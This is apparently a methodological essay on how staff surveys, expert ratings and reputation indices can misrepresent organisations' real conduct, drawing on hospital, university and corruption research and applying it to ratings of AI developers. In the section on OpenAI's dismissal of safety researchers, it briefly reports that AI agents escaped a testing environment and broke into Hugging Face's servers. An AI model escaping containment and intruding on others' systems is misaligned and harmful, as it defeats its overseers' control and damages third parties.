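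### Why staff answers can mislead

Employees of AI developers have reasons to protect their company. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Staff may have signed out of confidence in Altman, loyalty to colleagues or concern about the value of their shares, and the number of signatures doesn't show which. Loyal employees can also be worried. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say that nearly 400 employees signed a petition that July for an industry-wide slowdown, as reported in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*.

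Staff who own shares have a financial interest in the company's reputation. The Decoder reported in 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened former employees with the loss of shares, potentially worth millions, if they broke confidentiality terms. OpenAI did not dispute that the clauses existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, said he gave up his equity to be free to criticise the company. Anonymity protects respondents from reprisal but does not remove their financial interest, because a bad published score could still lower the value of their shares.

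Fear has an odd effect on questions about fear, because the people who are most afraid to speak are the least likely to say so. If p is the share of staff who really feel safe, and h is the share of the others who hide their fear, the survey will report

reported share = p + (1 − p) × h

If 55% of staff feel safe and a third of the rest hide their fear, 70% will report feeling safe, which would meet the Future of Life Institute's standard. A more frightened workforce, in which 40% feel safe and half of the rest hide their fear, would also score 70%. Respondents therefore need good reason to believe that the survey is anonymous, and it is easier to give them one if an outside organisation runs the survey and the company never sees individual answers.

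Surveys of current staff omit people who have left. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees distrust its approach to safety and 50 of them resign. The share of staff who distrust it falls from 10% to about 5%, so the survey result looks better even though nothing at the company has improved. Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had left OpenAI or lost their jobs there by May 2024. An exit survey, or a survey of everyone who worked at the company in the past two years, would capture some of these views if no agreement prevented former staff from answering.

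Small safety teams are also difficult to survey. If 60 of a company's 3,000 employees work on safety and all of them become afraid to speak, the company's overall score falls by at most two percentage points. Publishing the safety team's score separately would show the change, but in a team of eight the managers could guess who gave which answers. Averages from small groups are unreliable too. If colleagues at an AI company agreed only as much as those in the nuclear study did, the average of ten respondents would have a reliability of about 0.37, and it would take about 40 respondents to reach 0.70.

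A survey would deal with some of these problems if it included everyone, reported senior managers, technical staff and safety staff separately, and pooled small teams into larger groups. Comparing the managers' answers with those of other staff would be useful even if both groups were somewhat biased, because it would show whether executives report a much better climate than their engineers do.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

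In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on monitoring its AI models. In July, a group of the company's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incident, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI.

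ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders added that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, that the company debates safety every day, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

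Three AI safety researchers fired by OpenAI wrote to its safety oversight groups that communications about their dismissal had chilled a culture in which staff spoke freely and disagreed openly about safety. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, and he denied leaking intellectual property, which he thought the company was implying he had done. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with it. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes posts in which he said nobody gave him details or put the reasons in writing. Wang thought the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

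Both sides have an interest in their version, and without the investigation's findings outsiders cannot tell why OpenAI dismissed the three. Knowing the reason would not show whether the dismissals made colleagues afraid. Staff saw three people leave without a full public explanation, which could have frightened them even if OpenAI had good grounds, and the dismissals could have had little effect even if the researchers are right about the motive.

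A staff survey could help with this second question if OpenAI had asked the same questions before and after the dismissals. With 300 randomly chosen respondents each time, and about 70% agreeing that they could raise concerns without fear, a fall of more than about 7 percentage points would be unlikely to be chance. A steady score would be harder to interpret, since staff who had become afraid might hide their fear. The company would also need to check whether more people had ignored the survey or skipped that question.

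## How general reputation colours ratings of organisations

Many people heard that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers but know little else about how the company handles risk. If an index's makers asked those people how well OpenAI protects its model weights, some would probably give a lower rating because of the dismissals, which have nothing to do with cybersecurity. This is the halo effect, in which a respondent with no direct knowledge of one quality infers it from a general impression. That impression may come from fame, profits, a popular product or a recent scandal.

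A simplified formula shows what this does to the ratings:

rating of a quality = w × the respondent's direct knowledge of it + (1 − w) × general impression

A respondent's rating can be modelled as a weighted average of their direct knowledge of a quality and their general impression of the organisation, where w, from 0 to 1, is the weight on direct knowledge. For example, a company might make a general impression of 8 out of 10 but deserve 9 for its products, 5 for its treatment of whistleblowers and 4 for cybersecurity. A fully informed respondent (w = 1) gives it those three ratings. A respondent with a w of 0.25 gives it 8.25, 7.25 and 7, so the gap between its best and worst ratings shrinks from 5 points to 1.25, and its poor cybersecurity gets a good mark. If most respondents get their general impression from the same news coverage, averaging their answers does not remove this halo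 effect, because they share the same error.

A well-run company may be good at most things, so ratings that move together don't prove a halo effect. It is also hard to observe respondents letting a company's general reputation shape their ratings. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, gives the example of Dell, which *Fortune* ranked first among the world's most admired companies in February 2005. Two years later its results had slumped, its founder had removed the chief executive, and commentators were calling the company complacent and guilty of "hubris". Dell may really have become complacent, but the commentators knew about the slump when they wrote and could have inferred the complacency from it.

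### Fortune's most admired companies

Most research on halos in company ratings uses *Fortune*'s yearly survey of chief executives, directors and financial analysts, which began in the early 1980s. *In Search of Excellent Management* (Koch and Cebula, 1994) describes an edition that covered 33 industries. Respondents rated companies on eight attributes: financial soundness, use of assets, long-term investment value, quality of management, quality of products and services, innovation, use of talented staff, and responsibility to the community and the environment. The magazine averaged the eight ratings into an overall score.

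In 1994 Gerald Fryxell and Jia Wang tested how many distinct things the eight attributes measured. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why separate ratings rise and fall together, and concluded that all eight depended on a single factor, largely financial performance. Three of the attributes are plainly financial, so some of that result was built into the questionnaire. The rating for community and environmental responsibility followed the same factor, which is more telling because executives and analysts see a company's accounts far more often than its effects on communities or the environment. *Preliminary Evidence on the Structure and Determinants of Global Corporate Reputations* reports very similar correlations between attributes in *Fortune*'s 1997 global survey, so the pattern is not limited to the United States.

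The survey later grew to nine attributes, and for many years Apple came first on all of them, according to Collins in *Assessing business performance*. Collins doubts that Apple was the best company in the world at all nine, and thinks that respondents "just give their general impression nine times".

### Removing the effect of past profits

Brown and Perry (1994), in *Removing the Financial Performance Halo from Fortune's Most Admired Companies*, found that companies' earlier financial results heavily influenced the magazine's ratings of them. They argued that researchers should remove this influence before using the ratings to study anything else. The usual method is to predict each company's rating from its past results with linear regression and keep only the residual, the difference between the actual rating and the prediction.

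Suppose respondents rate five invented companies on community responsibility, and the only financial measure is past profit as a percentage of assets. The average profit is 6 and the average rating is 6.3. The regression slope is the sum of the products of each company's deviations from the two averages (12.0), divided by the sum of the squared profit deviations (40), or 0.3. The prediction is then

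predicted rating = 4.5 + 0.3 × profit

| Company | Profit (%) | Rating | Predicted rating | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | −0.2 |
| B | 4 | 6.3 | 5.7 | +0.6 |
| C | 6 | 5.6 | 6.3 | −0.7 |
| D | 8 | 7.3 | 6.9 | +0.4 |
| E | 10 | 7.4 | 7.5 | −0.1 |

E has the highest rating, but that rating is no higher than respondents usually give a company with its profits. B has the largest residual, so it moves from third place to first when the companies are ranked by residual.

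The method's weakness is that it removes the whole link between ratings and profit, including any part that is not a halo. Rich companies may do more for their communities because they can afford to. If half of the slope came from real differences in conduct, the right correction would use a slope of 0.15, and D would come first with an adjusted rating of 7.0, followed by E at 6.8, B at 6.6, C at 5.6 and A at 5.5. So three different companies can lead the ranking depending on how much of the link with profit is a halo, and the ratings and profits alone are not enough to work out that share. The problem is worse for ratings of management quality, since good profits are some evidence of good managers.

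The size of the halo also seems to vary over time. Flanagan, O'Shaughnessy and Palmer (2011), in *Re-Assessing the Relationship between the Fortune Reputation Data and Financial Performance*, repeated Brown and Perry's analysis of the 1991 survey with newer data and found a far weaker link between financial results and overall ratings. They also found that it matters whether researchers allow for differences between industries. They see the weaker link as good news for anyone who wants to use the ratings, because much of the variation comes from sources other than financial performance.

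That other source could still be a halo. *Under Construction*, a study of several decades of *Fortune* rankings, found that respondents rely heavily on whichever measures of financial success are popular at the time. A regression on only the older measures would miss a halo from newer ones.

### Physicians' nominations and hospital quality

Researchers can compare reputation with measures of care in hospital rankings. *U.S. News & World Report* ranks the top 50 American hospitals by medical specialty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Validity of hospital rankings* (2010), the magazine asked 600 randomly selected physicians for its 2009 edition to name the five best hospitals in their field for serious cases, ignoring cost and location. In most specialties it combined these nominations with data on outcomes, such as death rates, and on structure, such as nurse numbers and technology. The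 three parts had equal weight, according to Ofri's *Hospital Rankings*.

In *The role of reputation in U.S. News & World Report's rankings*, Sehgal (2010) re-ranked the top 50 hospitals in 12 specialties using reputation scores alone. The top hospital in every specialty was the same as in the published ranking, and agreement was 97% for the top five, 91% for the top ten and 89% for the top 20.

A component with a third of the weight can dominate in this way if its scores are much more spread out than the others. A few famous hospitals collect most of the nominations, while good hospitals tend to have similar death rates and staffing. Three invented hospitals show the effect on a scale from 0 to 100:

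| Hospital | Structure | Outcomes | Reputation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 62 | 58 | 90 | 70 |
| Q | 66 | 64 | 20 | 50 |
| R | 70 | 70 | 4 | 48 |

R is the best on both measures of care and comes last.

Sehgal also found almost no relationship between reputation and the objective measures. The squared rank correlation averaged 0.03, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17. This is weaker evidence against reputation than it appears, because he studied only hospitals already in the top 50. A hospital that few physicians name can make the list only if its objective scores are excellent, while a famous one can make it with average scores. Selecting hospitals by total score therefore lowers the correlation, even if famous hospitals are better on average nationwide. Sehgal states that his findings apply mainly to the order of the top 50 and not necessarily to the hundreds of unranked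 hospitals. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Searching for the best hospitals*, Ben Harder, who runs the rankings, accepts that reputation affects the order of the top 50 but says it has little effect on which hospitals get in.

A 2007 study led by Harlan Krumholz of Yale, described in the Los Angeles Times, avoided this problem by comparing hospitals in the 2003 top 50 with hospitals outside it. Most of the ranked hospitals had good survival rates after heart attacks, but a few had higher death rates than unranked hospitals. The list was therefore some guide to quality, but not a reliable one for any particular hospital.

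### How the weight of reputation has fallen

U.S. News has since reduced the weight of the nominations. It was 27.5% by the 2018–19 edition, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *U.S. News & World Report Best Hospitals Rankings 2018–19 Methodology* (2018). *U.S. News & World Report 2025–2026 Best Hospitals* (Duffy, Harris and colleagues, 2025) gives it as 15% in most specialties, 12% in four and 30% in rehabilitation. The magazine also replaced its small sample with a survey of 315,362 physicians, of whom 8.4% responded, and it gives less weight to physicians' nominations of hospitals where they work.

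The staff also adjust for the uneven spread of nominations in two steps. They treat any share above 25% as 25%, and then apply a logarithm, which narrows the gaps between hospitals with many nominations. In a specialty where reputation is worth 15 points, a hospital gets about 1.1 points if 1% of physicians name it, 9.7 if 12.5% do, and all 15 if 25% or more do.

In 2026 the magazine went further in heart care, dropping physicians' opinions from that specialty and raising the weight of outcomes from 45% to 80%, as Becker's Hospital Review's *US News revises Best Hospitals methodology* reports. Rankings in ophthalmology, psychiatry and rheumatology still depend entirely on nominations, according to Advisory Board's *US News unveils this year's list of top hospitals* (2026). Duffy and colleagues explain that physicians in these fields mostly treat outpatients, who face very little risk of death,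 so many of the usual measures do not apply. Ratings of AI developers also rely entirely on opinion where conduct is hardest to measure.

Harder said in Healthcare Innovation's *Hospital Rankings According to U.S. News* (2026) that the new heart ranking has the same top eight hospitals as the year before. Ranks changed more lower down, where MedStar Health's Washington hospital rose from 31st to 16th, according to MedStar's *What Our Top 20 Heart Care Rankings Mean for Your Health*. This rise does not show how much reputation had held the hospital back, because U.S. News also stopped counting patient volume and several other measures.

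The steady top eight suggests that the most famous heart hospitals have good outcomes, but the survey made up only 12% of the old score, so those hospitals may have led the old ranking even without it. A more direct test would correlate the last survey of heart specialists with the new outcome scores for every hospital, not just the ranked ones. U.S. News has the data to do this.

### How a published ranking affects the next survey

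Once a ranking is public, respondents to the next survey may consult or remember it. Bowman and Bastedo (2010), in *Anchoring effects in world university rankings*, looked for this in the first three years of the world ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, a British newspaper. Each year, academics listed up to 30 leading universities in their area, and these lists made up 40% of a university's overall score. The rest came from citations, staff numbers, employers' opinions and the share of foreign staff and students.

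Bowman and Bastedo expected an anchoring effect, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little. In a classic experiment, participants spun a wheel that stopped at either 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who had seen 10 estimated 25% on average, and those who had seen 65 estimated 45%.

The published reputation scores pooled several years of answers, so Bowman and Bastedo estimated each year's score. If a university scored 70 in 2004 and averaged 75 over 2004 and 2005, they calculated its 2005 score as 2 × 75 − 70 = 80. They then used a model of 197 universities to test whether a university's overall rank predicted its later reputation, after allowing for its earlier reputation.

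| Years | Effect of earlier overall rank on later reputation |
|---|---|
| 2004 to 2005 | 0.35 |
| 2004 to 2006 | 0.20 |
| 2005 to 2006 | 0.01 |

If two universities had the same reputation in 2004, and one was a standard deviation higher in the overall ranking, the higher-ranked one's reputation in 2005 would typically be 0.35 standard deviations higher. The first ranking was a new anchor for academics, who learned little more from the second. Reputation scores also became steadier from year to year after the first ranking came out.

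Chance could also explain this result. If the first survey happened to underrate some strong universities, their citations and other indicators would predict a recovery in the second survey, even if no academic had looked at the ranking. But the same should then have happened between 2005 and 2006, when Bowman and Bastedo found no effect. A World 100 Reputation Network survey of more than 800 academics and senior university staff gives more direct support for the influence of rankings. Academics named the best five universities in their field on the basis of active research, but after that they named the same few "super brands", and they looked back at past rankings when filling in reputation surveys.

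Bowman and Bastedo's results support the claim that the first edition of a popular ranking can shift reputations and that later editions may not. Their own conclusion, that rankings drive reputation and not the other way round, is broader. If the same pattern holds for a new index, improving its method in the third year may not undo an impression that the first edition created.

### When a reputation is informative

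Defenders of reputation scores argue that the scores reflect knowledge that no indicator captures. Duffy and colleagues say that a qualified physician who names a hospital among the best is in effect endorsing its staff's choices about tests and treatment, which are extremely difficult to measure nationally. Avery Comarow, the rankings editor at the time of Sehgal's study, told the Los Angeles Times that hospitals have to earn their good reputations, especially with the hardest cases.

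The *Fortune* survey provides some evidence for this view. In *Do Investors Mistake a Good Company for a Good Investment?*, Antunovich and Laster (1998) studied the shares of the most admired tenth of companies from 1983 to 1996. These shares earned an abnormal return (the return beyond what such shares would normally earn) of 3.2% in the year after each survey and 8.3% over three years. Share prices should already have reflected past profits, which were public, so the extra return suggests that respondents knew something investors had not yet taken into account, unless the calculation of a normal return left something out. However, this is evidence that executives and analysts can judge a company's financial prospects, and they may know much less about whether it pollutes rivers or how it treats whistleblowers.

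To tell knowledge from a halo, researchers could test whether reputation predicts later conduct better than the public indicators do alone:

later measured conduct = a + b × earlier indicators + c × earlier reputation

If c is clearly above zero, the reputation contained information that the indicators lacked. But a reputation can also create what it predicts by attracting good staff and money. Krumholz, whose own hospital ranks highly, says top hospitals have this advantage but do not always use it.

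Researchers could compare respondents who deal with an organisation directly with those who know it only by name. If the two groups give similar ratings but only the first group's can be traced to things they have seen, the second group is probably repeating the organisation's reputation. Organisations with uneven records are especially useful because respondents who can tell a hospital's excellent surgery from its poor infection control should rate the two differently, while those influenced by its general reputation will rate them the same.

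### What a halo would look like in ratings of AI developers

People can form a general impression of an AI developer from many things, including the quality of its chatbots, its chief executive's public image and its reputation for caring about safety. A halo effect would make a company's grades too similar across domains. The published grades for the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index are similar across its six domains, with an average pairwise correlation of about 0.85 when the letters are converted to numbers.

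Current Harms correlates with the other five domains at about 0.72 on average, while those five correlate with one another at about 0.92. Four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are safety benchmarks, on which outsiders test the companies' models, and the other domains depend much more on company documents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a C− for Current Harms and an F for Risk Assessment, so reviewers did not give each company the same grade in every domain.

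The high correlations elsewhere could arise without any effect of general reputation. A company with money and a large safety team can do well in every domain, and a company that publishes a lot gives reviewers evidence to reward in each of them. Averaging also makes the figures look more alike than any one reviewer's grades would, because individual quirks cancel out. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the reviewers who graded a company highly in one domain also did so in the others.

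A halo effect can also extend to a whole group of companies. The Future of Life Institute's main report makes the same three recommendations, word for word, to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, including that they stop deferring passively to regulators. All three lack a published safety framework, and the identical wording may only reflect how staff summarised the reviewers' comments. Still, a reader cannot tell whether reviewers judged each company separately or relied on a general impression of Chinese AI companies. To reduce this risk, the institute gives reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation so that they do not rely on assumptions from the United States and Europe.

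### How far evidence and written reasons limit a halo

In the earlier formula, a file of evidence raises w, because reviewers no longer need to guess about anything the file covers. For Meta, the file let the institute's reviewers make two separate judgements that a general impression would have merged. They found the company's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but thought its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined the policy.

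Where a company's file has no information, reviewers still have to give a grade, and the company's name is then the most informative thing on the page. They also choose how much each indicator counts, so a reviewer who admires a company can unknowingly give more weight to the indicators on which it does well.

The institute assigns reviewers to domains that match their expertise, and not all of them grade every domain. This helps a little, because it stops one person's impression from affecting all six grades. It does not correct an impression that the whole panel shares. Nor does it remove the influence of earlier editions, since the summer 2026 index was the fourth and the panel had barely changed. But Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so reviewers did not simply repeat the previous order.

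Written justifications would not always limit a halo effect, because anyone who has already settled on a grade can find a reason for it afterwards, as the explanations of Dell's decline may show. The institute's reviewers could add brief justifications but did not have to. A justification is a better safeguard if the reviewer writes it before choosing the grade and has to cite a particular item in the file, because another reader can then check whether the item supports the grade.

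Removing the companies' names would be a stronger safeguard, but an expert would recognise most companies from their documents. The makers of an index could instead measure the halo effect by asking experts to grade an invented company. All the experts would read the same evidence on safety, but half would be told that the company makes the most popular chatbot in the world and half that it makes an obscure one. Any difference between the two groups' average grades, beyond chance, would be a halo effect. If experts' grades typically varied by 0.9 of a grade, reliably detecting a difference of half a grade would take about 50 people in each group, far more than a panel of seven. Researchers would have to run the test on a larger group of similar experts and assume that the panel behaves the same way.

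## How perceptions compare with measured conduct

Experiments with invented companies could show whether a halo effect influences experts' grades, but not how far real organisations' grades are from their conduct. That requires an independent measure of the conduct. Some of the best examples of such measures come from research on corruption, because engineers can dig up a road to see how much stone went into it, and households can say whether an official has asked them for a bribe.

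### Road projects in Indonesian villages

*Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) compared what Indonesian villagers believed about a local road project with how much of its money had gone missing. The study covered 477 villages in Java that were building roads of rock, sand and gravel under a national programme, typically for about $8,800 each. A village committee bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it had spent.

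Olken's team then estimated what each road had really cost. Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points along the road, measured the materials in them, and used the road's length and width to calculate the total. Some material always gets lost during construction, so the team built four test roads to find out how much. Surveyors collected three to five prices for each material in neighbouring villages, without mentioning the road project, and asked workers about their pay. The measure of corruption was

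missing spending = ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated cost)

If a village reported spending 80 million rupiah on a road that cost 63 million, its missing spending would be 0.24, the study's average.

When the roads were nearly finished, interviewers asked 3,691 villagers how likely it was that the project involved corruption. About 64% saw no likelihood of it and 9% refused to answer. Olken counted refusals as suspicion because many who refused seemed uncomfortable saying there was corruption.

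Villagers were more likely to suspect corruption where more money was missing, but only slightly. About 36% of all villagers suspected corruption, and someone whose road had the average amount missing was about 3 percentage points more likely to suspect it than someone whose road had nothing missing. The link was statistically significant only after Olken allowed for how each villager had rated the president of Indonesia. Because everyone rated the same president, these ratings can be used in the same way as anchoring vignettes. They also reflect reluctance to criticise officials, which ratings of an invented case would not.

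Errors in the engineers' figures do not explain the weak link between perceptions and measured conduct. Olken split each road's sample holes and prices into two sets and used one to correct for errors in the other. The correction strengthened the link by less than a fifth.

Villagers' suspicions about their own road did carry some information about missing spending. Their opinions of the road project and of the village head correlated at 0.4, which is consistent with a halo effect. But the link between suspicion and missing spending was just as strong when Olken held constant their opinions of the village head, the village parliament and the subdistrict staff.

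### Cheating that villagers could not see

A committee can hide theft by overstating either the price of materials or the quantity. Villagers know what sand costs, but even an engineer cannot tell how much sand is in a road without measuring it. In Olken's data, a 10% overstatement of prices raised the chance that a villager suspected corruption by about 2 percentage points, while the same overstatement of quantities raised it by about 0.7 points, too small an effect to distinguish from chance.

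On average, reported prices were very close to market prices, and almost all the missing money came from overstated quantities. Olken suggests officials may have chosen the kind of cheating that villagers were least able to detect. The data cannot show their reasons, but any organisation that knows what outsiders can see has an incentive to do the same.

The villages were also part of an experiment in reducing corruption. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports that increasing government audits from 4% of projects to 100% cut missing spending by eight percentage points, or about 0.30 standard deviations. Suspicion among villagers fell by only 0.03 to 0.13 standard deviations, depending on the calculation, and most of these estimates could be due to chance. The audits mainly reduced the overstatement of quantities. Judging them by villagers' opinions would probably have led to the conclusion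 that they did little.

Perceived corruption can even be higher where measured corruption is lower. Compared with a village where everyone belonged to one ethnic group, the most mixed village would have 0.65 to 1 standard deviation more perceived corruption, but 0.73 standard deviations less missing spending. Olken attributes this to lower trust in mixed villages, which led more people to attend the meetings where the committee had to account for the money and so discouraged theft. Attendance was 22% higher in mixed villages. However, only 9% of the villages had much ethnic mixing, so the result depends on a small part of the sample.

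### Experts and households in eight African countries

The experts behind country indices are often much further from what they judge than the villagers, who were judging a road near their homes. *Are international databases on corruption reliable* (2010), by Mireille Razafindrakoto and François Roubaud, compares experts' beliefs with the experiences of more than 35,000 adults in eight African countries. The detailed results are in their working paper, *Peut-on se fier aux bases de données internationales sur la Corruption* (2006).

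Between 2001 and 2003, national statistics offices asked adults in each country's main city whether they had been victims of corruption by officials in the past year. The researchers then asked about 350 experts, including academics, aid workers, senior officials and politicians, to choose one of the countries and guess what percentage of the people surveyed there had said yes. Because the experts were estimating the survey's own figure, their answers could not differ from it merely because the two groups had different kinds of corruption in mind.

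| Country | Adults reporting corruption | Experts' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Niger | 8.2% | 53.4% |
| Benin | 8.7% | 53.7% |
| Togo | 9.6% | 59.2% |
| Mali | 10.1% | 49.1% |
| Senegal | 10.8% | 50.8% |
| Burkina Faso | 15.2% | 38.0% |
| Madagascar | 16.3% | 54.0% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 16.5% | 58.2% |

Overall, 13% of adults reported corruption, while the experts guessed 52%, and 94% of experts guessed too high. The experts also got the order of the countries wrong, with a correlation of −0.13 between their guesses and the household figures. They thought Burkina Faso had the least corruption, but it had the third most. They thought Togo had the most, but it had the third least.

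Razafindrakoto and Roubaud think that Togo's authoritarian government probably influenced the experts' view of its officials, which would be a halo effect. Alternatively, Togolese respondents may have hidden their experiences out of fear. But the researchers point out that fewer than 10% of respondents in Togo said democracy worked well there, compared with an average of 61% across the eight countries, so people were willing to criticise the government. This makes concealment less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people who criticise a government may still be unwilling to admit to a bribe.

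The correlation of −0.13 is also imprecise because it comes from only eight countries. It is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6, and leaving out Burkina Faso alone would raise the estimate to about 0.3. The study is much stronger evidence that experts misjudge the amount of petty corruption than that they cannot tell which countries have more of it.

Some of the errors also came from the experts' own views and backgrounds. Experts who favoured a small role for the state in the economy guessed 5 to 6 percentage points higher than others. Governance specialists guessed about 6 points lower than other experts, which was slightly more accurate, but those who said they knew the country well guessed about 6 points higher. The experts also thought that 32% of the population considered it acceptable for an official to take a bribe, when about 5% did.

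The experts' guesses did correlate with the World Bank's index of control of corruption, at −0.67 (negative because a high score on the index means less corruption). The index correlated at 0.35 with the household figures, which is in the wrong direction but too weak to distinguish from chance. If an auditor had compared only the guesses and the index, their agreement would have looked like a sign of accuracy.

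### Wealth, democracy and religion

*What Do Corruption Indices Measure* (Donchev and Ujhelyi, 2013) made a similar comparison for 43 countries. Its measure of conduct came from an international crime survey, which asked people whether any government official had asked or expected them to pay a bribe in the past year. In 2000 the share who said yes ranged from 0.1% in the United Kingdom to 36% in Uganda.

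In a regression that predicted the World Bank's index from the bribery rate alone, a bribery rate 10 percentage points higher went with a score 0.77 standard deviations worse. When the regression also included country characteristics such as wealth, religion and democratic history, the same difference in bribery went with a score only 0.07 standard deviations worse, which could be due to chance. Richer countries, countries with more Protestants and countries with a democratic past had better scores than others with the same bribery rate. The results were similar when a survey of firms in 58 countries replaced the household survey.

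Latvia and Ukraine had almost identical bribery rates, but Ukraine's index score was nearly a standard deviation worse. Most of that gap corresponds to differences in wealth, religion and dependence on natural resources. Argentina and Colombia had almost the same index score, though people in Argentina experienced much less bribery.

Part of the effect of wealth may not be bias, because poor countries may have more of the corruption that bribery surveys miss. Wealth could also be a proxy for true bribery rates where the survey measured them badly. The case for bias is stronger for religion and democracy. Donchev and Ujhelyi found that, among countries of similar wealth, neither a larger share of Protestants nor a democratic past reliably went with less bribery, although both went with better scores.

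### Why a correlation of −0.64 can also be right

Transparency International reports a correlation of −0.64 between its 2014 scores and the share of people who had paid bribes, which seems to conflict with these studies. But Donchev and Ujhelyi find an even closer link before they add the other characteristics. The bribery rate alone accounts for 60% of the variation in the World Bank's index, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.77. They dispute how much the index adds to what one could guess about bribery from a country's wealth, religion and history.

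The African study looked at countries that were much more alike. The standard deviation of its eight bribery rates was about 3.5 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the 43 countries. Suppose that r is the correlation across a wide range of countries, and u is the standard deviation of bribery rates in a narrower group divided by the standard deviation in the wide one. If experts make errors of the same size everywhere, then

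correlation in the narrow group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

A correlation of 0.64 (ignoring the sign) falls to about 0.28 when the standard deviation of the scores is 0.35 times as large. With only eight countries, chance could easily produce a correlation of −0.13 instead.

A similar calculation shows how often scores put two countries in the right order. If d is the difference between their bribery rates in standard deviations, and the errors follow a normal distribution, then

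chance of the right order = Φ(r × d / √(2 × (1 − r²)))

| Difference in bribery rates (standard deviations) | Chance that the scores are in the right order |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 96% |

An index with a correlation of 0.64 can distinguish very different countries, but it ranks two similar ones little better than chance. Its performance may also vary along the scale. Donchev and Ujhelyi found that the World Bank's index responded less and less to bribery as bribery became more common. Their fitted curve implies that a rise in bribery from 0% to 10% worsens a country's score by 1.4 standard deviations, a rise from 10% to 20% worsens it by 0.7, and a rise from 20% to 30% makes almost no difference.

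A correlation between countries at one time also provides little evidence about whether scores follow changes in bribery. If every country's score stayed the same for ten years, the correlation would remain high as long as the countries' bribery rates stayed in roughly the same order. The Corruption Perceptions Index is steady, as we saw earlier, and Heywood and Rose found nearly the same for the World Bank's index, whose 2000 scores explained 86% of the variation in 2011 scores. The remaining 14% includes both real changes and errors, so they consider year-to-year movements likely to mislead.

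Surveys of experience can detect rapid changes. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud describe surveys in Madagascar's capital, where the share of people reporting corruption fell between 1995 and 2001 and then doubled within a year after a disputed presidential election.

### Household bribes and high-level corruption

If a government has honest clerks but its ministers steal from the defence budget, few households will report bribery, but experts will be right to give the country a bad score. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud accept this and say their results do not directly invalidate the World Bank's index, because it covers more than petty corruption.

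The argument is weaker against the guesses in the African study and the villagers' opinions in Olken's study, because both concerned the conduct that the researchers measured. It is stronger against Donchev and Ujhelyi, who assume that a country's corruption is a single quantity that both household surveys and expert indices reflect. If levels of petty and high-level corruption often differ, some of what they call bias may be accurate information about corruption among ministers.

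Measuring high-level corruption requires other records. In *Reported Corruption vs. Experience of Corruption in Public Procurement Contracts*, Gauthier and Lesné (2018) classified about 68% of the public contracts in their Madagascar data from 2013 and 2014 as at risk of corruption because the contracts were awarded in ways that did not comply with the procurement code. But officials can break procurement rules through incompetence or haste, so the figure measures warning signs rather than actual bribery.

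Surveys of experience have errors too. U4's *Pitfalls in measuring corruption with citizen surveys* (2024) reports that in Spain 89% of respondents thought corruption was widespread and about 1% had experienced it. It warns that both figures may be wrong, because people know that bribery is illegal and often deny it, and they report more of it when the survey method gives them more anonymity. *How petty is petty corruption* found that African firms reported bribes 4 to 15 times higher when they gave them as a percentage of sales than as an amount of money. Such errors could distort country rankings if people hide more where they are more afraid.

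### When perceptions follow conduct

Perceptions match conduct more closely when respondents can observe it, as the villagers' better detection of inflated prices shows. The same should apply within a ranking of AI developers. An outside expert can test a released model and check whether the company published test results for it, but cannot see who has access to its weights. Reviewers' grades for publication and for the behaviour of released models therefore deserve more trust than their grades for internal security. An index could also encourage companies to put more effort into what reviewers can see and less into the rest.

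Recent contact seems to make perceptions more accurate, though the evidence is mixed. Donchev and Ujhelyi describe a study by Gonzales and colleagues (2007) of firms in Africa and Latin America. Firms that had recently requested something like a permit without being asked for a bribe thought corruption was less of a problem than firms that had made no request. This suggests that people without contact tend to assume the worst. But Olken found no sign that villagers who lived near the road judged the project more accurately, and in Donchev and Ujhelyi's survey of individuals, the correlation between having been asked for a bribe and thinking bribes likely was only 0.09. One person's dealings with officials in a year are a tiny sample of what happens in a country, so it would be reasonable to draw little from them, though they would be a much better guide to a single office.

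Narrow questions leave less room for general attitudes to affect the answers. U4 describes an experiment in which supporters of the government gave more optimistic answers about corruption than its opponents did. The gap grew by about half when the survey asked about political affiliation first. People asked whether corruption has increased in the country can base their answer on whatever comes to mind, such as a politician they dislike. "Did this company test whether the model could help with cyberattacks before releasing it?" has a definite answer, unlike "Is this company responsible?"

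But respondents who lack the relevant information can still get a narrow question wrong. The experts in the African study answered a precise question about a specific figure, and their guesses were four times too high.

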